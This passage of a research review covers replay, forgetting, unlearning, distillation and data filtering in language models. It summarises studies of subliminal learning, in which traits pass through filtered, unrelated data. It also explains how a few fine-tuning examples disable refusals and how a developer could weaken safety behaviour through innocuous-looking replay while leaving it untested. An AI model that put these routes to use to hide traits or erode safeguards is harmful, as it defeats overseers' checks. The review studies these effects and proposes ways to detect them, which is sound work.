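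For rehearsal, it matters more whether principles survive later training better than examples do. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, then continued with reinforcement learning. The model started ahead of one that had not seen the documents and stayed ahead throughout. But the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it kept exercising the behaviour being tested. A harder test would train a model on the same documents, then on thousands of examples of German summaries or Python code, with no safety data.

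## Does knowledge disappear when it is left out of rehearsal?

A model often loses the ability to use knowledge left out of rehearsal long before that knowledge disappears from its weights. For example, a model that stops refusing harmful requests after training on thousands of German summaries may still have everything it needs to refuse them. Training a model to suppress knowledge also usually hides it without removing it. Knowledge is most nearly absent when the weights never learned it, either because a developer filtered it out of the pretraining data or because an untrained network learned only from the outputs of a model that no longer shows it.

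### Gone, weakened or unexpressed

When a model gives a wrong answer, the knowledge it needed can be in one of three states. It may be gone, so that the weights hold no more of it than those of a model that never saw the material. It may be weakened, with some trace left but not enough to produce the answer. Or it may be intact, but the model no longer applies it to questions of this kind.

The easiest test is to ask the question another way. A model that fails a direct question may still pick the right answer from a list. But a model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option test of biology related to weapons, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they scored each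 answer without showing the model the alternatives.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations. But a probe may detect the topic without detecting any knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained models on text with medical content removed. The largest models scored about as badly as guessing on medical exam questions, yet a probe could tell medical words from other words almost as well as in a normal model.

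Savings, or faster relearning, are usually more informative. A researcher briefly trains the model on the missing material and checks whether it learns faster than a model that never knew it. Without this comparison, fast relearning may only mean the material is easy, which is why the return of the rats' old map could not show that the memory had survived. In a variant, the researcher retrains the model on half of the missing facts and tests it on the other half. Any facts from the second half that come back must already have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include them. Failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than success, because a better question or longer retraining might still bring it out.

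### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

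Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from many points in this training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all of them correctly, and copies from the end of training answered 96% correctly. The model had therefore kept almost all of the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten, but had stopped expressing it. The researchers call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task.

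They found something similar with refusals. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that recast it as wholly obedient cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The effects of the original safety training probably survived, since ten examples seem too few to delete them and another ten too few to rebuild them. But refusing direct requests is easy to learn, so the evidence would be stronger if ten refusals did much less for a model that had never had safety training.

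In the biography experiment, the early damage came mainly from changes to the model's bottom layers, which process the input first. The table shows how well several methods protected the old answers. The model learned more than 99% of the new answers in every run listed.

| Protection | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 13.5% |
| Self-generated replay | 18.9% |
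| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Self-generated replay did badly because the samples were poor. Fewer than a fifth remained after the researchers discarded those that were malformed, repeated or unfaithful to the old data.

With real replay, the model's way of answering still collapsed in the first steps, then recovered as training on the mixture continued. This may explain why, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, replaying the biographies of half the people protected much of what the model knew about the other half. Practicing some of the old facts may maintain the model's ability to retrieve facts of that kind, including those that are not replayed.

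*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) applies the earlier explanation for fragile refusals to forgetting in general. If only the first few tokens of an answer have gone wrong, a small correction can restore the rest.

Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, had already argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed. Further fine-tuning on a related task quickly revives the capabilities hidden by the wrapper.

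### Near-total loss without replay

Some small models seem to have lost far more. Without replay, Wang and colleagues' model completely answered only 5% of the questions about the people it had learned first, and their theory predicts that such associations eventually vanish. But the 5% doesn't show how much retraining could have brought back. Zheng and colleagues' model scored almost as low, at 11%, on the same kind of measure.

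The two results may also describe different stages of one process, in which a model quickly loses access to facts and more slowly loses the facts themselves. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model lost access to the old facts almost at once, while the share it could recover fell gradually, by about four percentage points over the rest of a 62,500-step run. Wang and colleagues' theory describes the end point.

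If leaving knowledge out of rehearsal makes it harder to access but doesn't erase it, then doing so is a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge, which could stay recoverable through much of an ordinary training run. It is also less of a threat to useful knowledge than the scores suggest, provided that somebody notices the loss and retrains the model.

### Unlearning and the retain set

Unlearning is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge and keep everything else. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, write the usual objective as

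total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the examples it should no longer handle. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed. The retain loss is computed on the retain set, the examples the model should still handle well. According to *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), developers usually use either the next-token loss or a KL penalty as the retain loss, the same two choices as in replay.

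Unlearning is therefore selective rehearsal that also trains against part of the model's knowledge. The retain set defines what the training protects, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* points out that no retain set can cover everything a model knows.

The three-weight model shows how much depends on this choice. With all its weights at zero, it correctly outputs 0 for A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and D = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose unlearning A means moving the output for A from 0 to 1 with the smallest possible change in the weights.

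| Retain set | Final weights | Squared error on B | Squared error on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| D | (1, −1.33, 0) | 1.78 | 0 |
| B and D | No solution | – | – |

Retaining B has no benefit, because unlearning A doesn't damage B anyway. Retaining D protects D but badly damages B. Retaining both makes it impossible to unlearn A, because D is a mixture of A and B, so any weights that answer B and D correctly also answer A correctly. A language model has far more capacity than this, but some of what a developer wants to remove may likewise follow from what the developer wants to keep.

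### Damage near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove a general form of this result in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. When a linear model unlearns one example by gradient ascent, the extra squared error on a retained example is nearly proportional to the square of its overlap with the forgotten one. In the top row of the table, D's overlap with A is 0.8 and its squared error is 0.64 times A's.

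They then trained an image classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object, made it unlearn half of its pictures of couches, and compared it with a network retrained from scratch without those pictures. After gradient ascent, its accuracy on all the retained training pictures was 98.6%, only 1.3 percentage points below the retrained network's. Its accuracy on the couch pictures it was supposed to keep was 66.6%, which is 33.1 points below, but this drop barely showed in the overall average.

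Dolgova and Stich studied a method that trains a model to give random answers on the examples it is meant to forget. They proved that, for a simple classifier, rehearsing the whole retain set at the same time can correct the answers on that set but still leave errors on new inputs that resemble the forgotten examples.

They trace the errors to the random labels. The retrained network still recognised 47% of the deleted couches because it had seen other couches, so training a model to label the deleted ones at random moves it away from the right result. When they took the labels from a small network trained on the most similar retained pictures, accuracy on the remaining couches rose to 97.4%. The labels used in the forget term therefore matter, as does the choice of retain set.

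In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage from unlearning spreads in language models. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. The table shows how accurately a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions about the passages after gradient ascent.

| Material | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
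|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The average damage to perplexity fell in the same order for both models and all three unlearning methods. It declined only gently with distance from the target, though. Accuracy on unrelated topics fell by almost a third as much as accuracy on the target, and the model still answered more than half of the questions about passages it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent had no retain term here, so nothing in the loss protected other knowledge. The other two methods did far less damage, but they raised perplexity on the passages meant to be forgotten by at most 65%.

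Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning began. For the Llama model and gradient ascent, a predictor based mainly on the similarity between the forget set and the test passages explained 82% of the variation in damage on topics it had not been trained on. On a further held-out topic, the best predictor explained 71%. This fits the rival view that overlap determines which knowledge is at risk.

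### Which retain set protects best?

Since the damage is worst near the forget set, a developer might rehearse the nearest neighbours most. Xu and colleagues tested this with what they call adaptive neighbourhood sampling. They rank the retain examples by how close their internal representations are to those of the forget set, and sample each in proportion to

weight = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − r/n),

where r is the example's rank, n is the number of examples that count as neighbours, and β sets the strength. With β = 4 and n = 200, the nearest example would appear about five times as often as a distant one, the 100th three times as often, and everything from the 200th onwards at the normal rate.

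Researchers made a Llama model forget facts about well-known people, using reinforcement learning with either PPO or GRPO. They scored the model by how much of the correct answer it still gave.

| Training | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| PPO, even sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbours sampled more | 23.7 | 67.7 |
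| GRPO, even sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbours sampled more | 22.6 | 71.1 |

The comparison is good evidence for the hypothesis, at least in unlearning, because the pool of retain examples stayed the same and only the frequency of each one changed. It also shows the limits of rehearsal, since the better selection recovered only about a quarter of the damage to neighbouring facts. That damage did not show up on a general knowledge test, where the original model scored 63.3 and the two final models scored 63.5 and 63.0.

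Facts can be close to the forgotten material in several ways. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) made a model forget 20 little-known people and compared the effects of retaining different kinds of related facts, or neighbours. If the target is a historian born in Florence, facts about Florence are direct neighbours and facts about other historians are indirect ones. Using a mixture of the two balanced forgetting and retention better than using a single kind. They also cite earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to answers to questions with similar wording, so unlearning when one person was born may damage the model's answers about other people's birthdays.

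They also criticise the common practice of pairing each forget example with one retain example. With their 98 forget examples and 1,801 retain examples, each training pass would skip about 95% of the material the model was supposed to keep.

Broad knowledge seems easier to protect. In an experiment from *RA²* (2026), repeating 25 distinct passages to match the volume of 500 preserved general knowledge about as well as using 500 distinct passages (56.0% against 56.6%). The same change raised some scores on adjacent knowledge and lowered others. However, retain data that covers a narrow range of subjects can do harm. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods lost about 15 percentage points on the tasks they should have preserved when the retain data came only from social science.

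*GRACE* (2026) argues that similarity may not identify the best examples and selects them by their gradients instead, which is reasonable because interference depends on gradients. Results also depend on how researchers test retention. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that models looked well preserved when tested on the retain set used in training, but showed substantial losses on questions at a range of distances from the target. Training on a broader retain set improved every method except RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on forget text towards a random pattern and holds it steady on retain text.

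### Distilling into a fresh network

All these methods start from weights that contain the unwanted knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much that matters, using a savings test with the right comparison. They pretrained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions nearly matched.

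When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This network gave almost the same outputs as the formerly bilingual model and differed from it only in its starting weights, so the formerly bilingual model must have kept something from its earlier training. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. So even thorough tests of a model's answers can't establish that knowledge is gone.

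A developer who wants to remove knowledge rarely has a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the skill in a teacher model, then distilled that model by training a fresh network on its predictions. The fresh network relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. However, the teacher's faults carried over to the fresh network. Distillation worked less well from a teacher unlearned with the RMU method, which scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted arithmetic, than from one that scored 80% and 1.3%.

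Distillation is the extreme case of selective rehearsal, because the student starts untrained and learns only from the teacher's predictions on the distillation text. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, also keeps whatever training doesn't disturb. The distillation text could include Korean without teaching the student much of it, because the teacher's Korean had been suppressed and its predictions on Korean text revealed little about the language. The student will presumably also fail to learn useful skills that the text rarely exercises.

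Starting again from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random weights, β sets the amount of noise, and α controls how much of the old model survives. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, for 60–80% of the computation.

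The method worked less well on a larger model. In a test of hazardous knowledge with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 5%. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If a developer keeps the material out of pretraining, there is nothing to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, every one that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. On a test that did not show the answer choices, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing, and their general abilities did not suffer.

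The filtered models also passed a savings test. They resisted relearning through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on related text, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood.

The researchers also fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous material, soon stopped working, and the hidden knowledge returned even though the Wikipedia text did not teach it. The filtered models showed no such change. Suppression is evidently a learned behaviour that later training can weaken, as it weakens refusals, so it may need rehearsal of its own, while a model that never learned the material does not need that rehearsal.

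A model trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information that appeared in its prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no combination withstood every attack.

Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, with no visible loss in other subjects.

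They also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. The unlearned model started with a much worse score on medical text than the filtered one, but it needed only a thirteenth as much retraining text to return to normal, so it had kept more of the knowledge.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with individual words removed refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it only had to learn to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. The model trained on data with whole documents removed generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

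It is uncertain whether these results hold for the largest models. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but K2-Horizon's largest model has about 200 times as many weights as their largest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. It also asks whether they could work out unsafe knowledge from harmless text that passed the filter, as B and D together determined A.

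Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a danger a developer discovers later. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but that none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs.

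## Could selective rehearsal change a model without anyone noticing?

A model can lose abilities during post-training while its average test scores stay the same. A loss is especially easy to miss when the skill appears in neither the rehearsal data nor the tests. Rehearsal on a model's own samples might also preserve traits that nobody could spot by reading those samples, but the main experiments on these traits did not involve rehearsal.

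Whether anyone notices a change depends on what they measure. Many omissions from rehearsal will be accidents, and a developer who forgets to rehearse a skill may well forget to test it too. A developer could also omit a skill on purpose. The effect on the weights would be the same, and testing the skill would reveal the omission in either case. But a developer who wanted the skill to fade could also leave it out of the tests, so someone else would have to choose what to test.

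### Averages can hide losses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. A loss is a question that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and a gain is the reverse. Gains offset losses in average accuracy, so it stays the same when the two are equal.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. It could have answered the same 70 correctly both times, or lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. If the lost answers were all about drug interactions and the gained ones about algebra, the model would be less safe to use in a pharmacy, though its score would still be 70%.

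Some of these changes may only be luck. A model that guesses among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong, so 30 wrong answers suggest about 10 lucky ones. The researchers estimate the losses due to chance as

share of lucky answers before × share of wrong answers after,

which here is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 questions in 100. Subtracting them leaves 7 losses, and the same correction leaves 7 gains.

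The correction may be too small because it assumes that the questions a model guesses at after training are unrelated to the ones it guessed at before. If the model guesses at the same 40 questions both times, chance alone would turn 40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5 right answers into wrong ones on average. The overall pattern hardly changed when the researchers used a stricter count, limited to questions on which two runs of the same model agreed.

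The table shows the corrected figures for two models after instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant.

| Questions | Qwen 2.5 32B: lost | Qwen 2.5 32B: gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Language | 8.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 4.5% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| General knowledge | 15.3% | 7.7% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
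| Culture | 15.2% | 3.0% | 25.3% | 3.9% |

Llama's average rose by only 0.6 points, although more than a fifth of its answers changed. Separate averages for each subject would show the losses in culture and general knowledge, but not those in language, where Qwen gained almost as much as it lost.

The culture figures come from two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The base models' prompts also included worked examples and the tuned models' prompts did not, which may explain some of the changes. A measured loss can also be a marking error, as when some models trained on code put the right answer inside a program and the marking software missed it.

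### Skills missing from both the replay and the tests

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills worth keeping, the replay data omits 100 of them, and the tests omit 100. If the omissions are unrelated, about 10 skills will be missing from both. If the developer built the replay data and the tests from the same list, the same 100 skills will be missing from both. Adaptive replay does not solve this, since *Replay on Demand* can respond only to forgetting within its replay pool.

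A loss of this kind went unreported in a set of publicly released models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on answers from Claude Opus that reflected a philosophy of impermanence. They wanted the model to behave less selfishly in fictional tests where it could let a person die or copy itself elsewhere. They did not report any tests of its other abilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) later tested the models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found that they did worse than the original Qwen3-32B.

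De la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing general questions that Qwen had answered itself into the alignment training, and misconduct stayed low. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not restore the accuracy. When they added Qwen's answers only after the alignment training, the science score recovered but the good behaviour faded.

They then continued training two of the released models on harmless general examples. Science scores again recovered while misconduct rose. At its worst, the model trained only on Claude's answers had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour. For instance, if misconduct had fallen from 60% to 10%, that loss would bring it back to 54%. A model that had first trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run.

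A developer who tracked only GPQA would have concluded that this training helped the model, and a reviewer who read the data would have found nothing harmful in it. Somebody who wanted to weaken the behaviour could therefore deliberately choose the same data and call it ordinary replay.

Other experiments also show that a model's refusals can change while its capability scores hold steady. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, Mistral refused many more harmless requests while its coding scores stayed flat. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs could weaken its refusals while its mathematics and instruction following held up.

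### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Self-generated replay can also rehearse a model's unwanted behavior, as it did with Llama 3's unsafe answers. Developers can filter the samples, but research on subliminal learning suggests that removing all visible signs of the behavior may not be enough to prevent this.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe a typical version in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

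The three-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher starts with weights of (0, 0, 0) and acquires the trait of answering 3 to the input (1, 1, 1). Its weights become (1, 1, 1), which also changes its answer to the input (1, 0, 0) from 0 to 1. A student that starts at (0, 0, 0) and learns only the teacher's new answer to (1, 0, 0) ends at (1, 0, 0). It now answers 1 to the input (1, 1, 1), so it has acquired a third of the trait without training on that input.

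More generally, let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. When the student takes a small step towards the teacher's answer on an input x, the dot product of that step with Δ is proportional to

(x · Δ)²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues of a similar result for neural networks that start from the same weights.

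In this model, a trait passes only if it has changed the teacher's answers on the unrelated data. Language models seem to behave similarly. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer.

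### When the transfer works

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small Pythia models, most with 160 million weights. They compared students that learned from a teacher with a favourite animal with control students that learned from an ordinary model. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among only the students that beat every control.

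| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

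The training method also affects subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and found that transfer was strongest when the added matrices were medium-sized. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they regard subliminal learning as an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. But their model was much smaller, and their result does not show that the effect is common in full fine-tuning of large models.

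Transfer also depends on the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. It mentioned them in 13% when the system prompt was empty, not far above the original model's 9%.

This sensitivity makes a trait easy to miss. Vo and colleagues taught a Qwen model to prefer owls, then passed the preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers that the previous generation had produced. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of its 180 answers.

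However, the students still had the preference. On every test prompt, their internal activity was shifted in the same direction as in the models originally taught to like owls. When the researchers added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activity, the original model mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

These results come from one harmless preference in one model. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three starting models because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rate of decay may not be typical. To measure the shift, they needed models they knew had the trait. A developer looking for an unknown trait would not have such models.

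### Could replay preserve hidden traits?

The concern about replay is an inference, because none of these experiments tested whether self-generated replay preserves an unwanted trait. The students started without the trait and acquired it, whereas a model that rehearses its own samples already has the trait and might otherwise lose it during new training.

Replay meets the most favourable condition for transfer, because the model that writes the samples and the model that trains on them start from the same weights. A KL penalty could be especially effective at transferring a preference. Tang and colleagues also trained students on ordinary text, using the teacher's probabilities for every next token as the target. They screened the text for the target animal, but words related to it appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as in the original model.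 When they removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not stop. Reading the replay text would not reveal the preference, because it is in the probabilities.

There are also reasons to doubt that replay would preserve much. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a persona or belief and trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. They grew reliably only when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs. A trait tied to a particular system prompt might also hardly affect the replay text, because Marek and colleagues sampled that text without any conversation around it.

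The closest evidence is that good behaviour faded in the models de la Fuente and Conmy studied. Training on Qwen's own answers to general questions may have pulled the model back towards its earlier dispositions, if those answers carried traces of them. But ordinary forgetting explains the result equally well, since the general questions didn't exercise the new behaviour.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model an odd preference, then training two copies on new material that normally weakens it. One copy would also rehearse the model's own samples, with every mention of the preference removed. If the preference fell from 90% to 20% without rehearsal but only to 70% with it, the filtered samples had helped preserve it. A third copy could rehearse samples from a model without the preference, to check whether rehearsal simply slows all change.

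### Reasons to expect fewer hidden losses

Broad training data protects many skills that nobody listed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* includes three reasoning models built from the same 7-billion-weight Qwen assistant. For the model trained on code, 17.7% of all questions went from right to wrong, after a correction for guessing. The figures for the two trained on broader mixtures were 12.6% and 8.4%. On safety and truthfulness questions, the figure was 14.2% for the code model and just under 9% for each of the other two. The models differed in other ways too, so breadth may not explain the whole gap.

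Five models that had learned to reason from small datasets lost only 2.6% to 7.7%, so a few hundred extra examples are less likely to remove a wide range of knowledge than a long, narrow training run. However, ten examples were enough to disable refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

Related skills also share weights, so rehearsing some can protect others, as it did with the invented biographies. Rehearsal gives the least protection to skills unlike anything in the replay data.

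Test suites are also broad. The same study covers nearly 100 subjects and sub-tests, and a large loss in any common academic skill would probably show up in one of them. But most of these tests are multiple-choice exam questions, which are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has tools, a long task and an unusual instruction. An unnoticed loss is therefore more plausible for a rarely used behaviour than for a broad skill such as arithmetic.

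### Checks that could reveal a change

The most basic check is to compare answers before and after training, separately for each capability. Researchers already do this. *Replay on Demand* reports results for four groups of capabilities, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* comes with a public record of the individual answers. Testing the unchanged model several times shows how many answers flip by chance. There is much less published evidence on whether companies routinely make these comparisons when they choose replay data.

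Some tests should cover skills that are deliberately absent from the replay pool. Ideally, someone who did not design the training would choose these tests after the replay data is final, so that the developer could not rehearse for them. De la Fuente and Conmy, as outsiders, found a loss in this way using GPQA, but only because the models were public. Keeping the test questions secret would also stop them from leaking into later replay sets.

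If a score falls, researchers can use a relearning test to check whether the knowledge is really gone, as they already do in studies of forgetting and unlearning. These tests are less useful for finding unknown losses, because researchers have to suspect that a particular skill has been lost before they know to retrain it.

Tools for finding hidden traits are still at the research stage. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in a model's weights, without seeing the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing the weight changes produced by several datasets. For example, if three datasets change two weights by (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which keeps the shared change to the first weight and cancels the dataset-specific changes to the second. This works only if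 the trait appears consistently in every change and is unrelated to the tasks.

If developers disclosed what they rehearsed, outsiders could see which skills the developers had not rehearsed and choose better tests. Some developers already disclose this, as Locai Labs did for Jupiter-N, but Marek and colleagues note that most open-weight models come without public pretraining data.

For self-generated replay, outsiders would also need to know the prompts, the filters, and how the developer had trained the model that wrote the samples. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model on documents that included statements of a preference. When they moved those statements from the end of the documents to the start, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Testing only the teacher's behaviour would not have predicted this difference.
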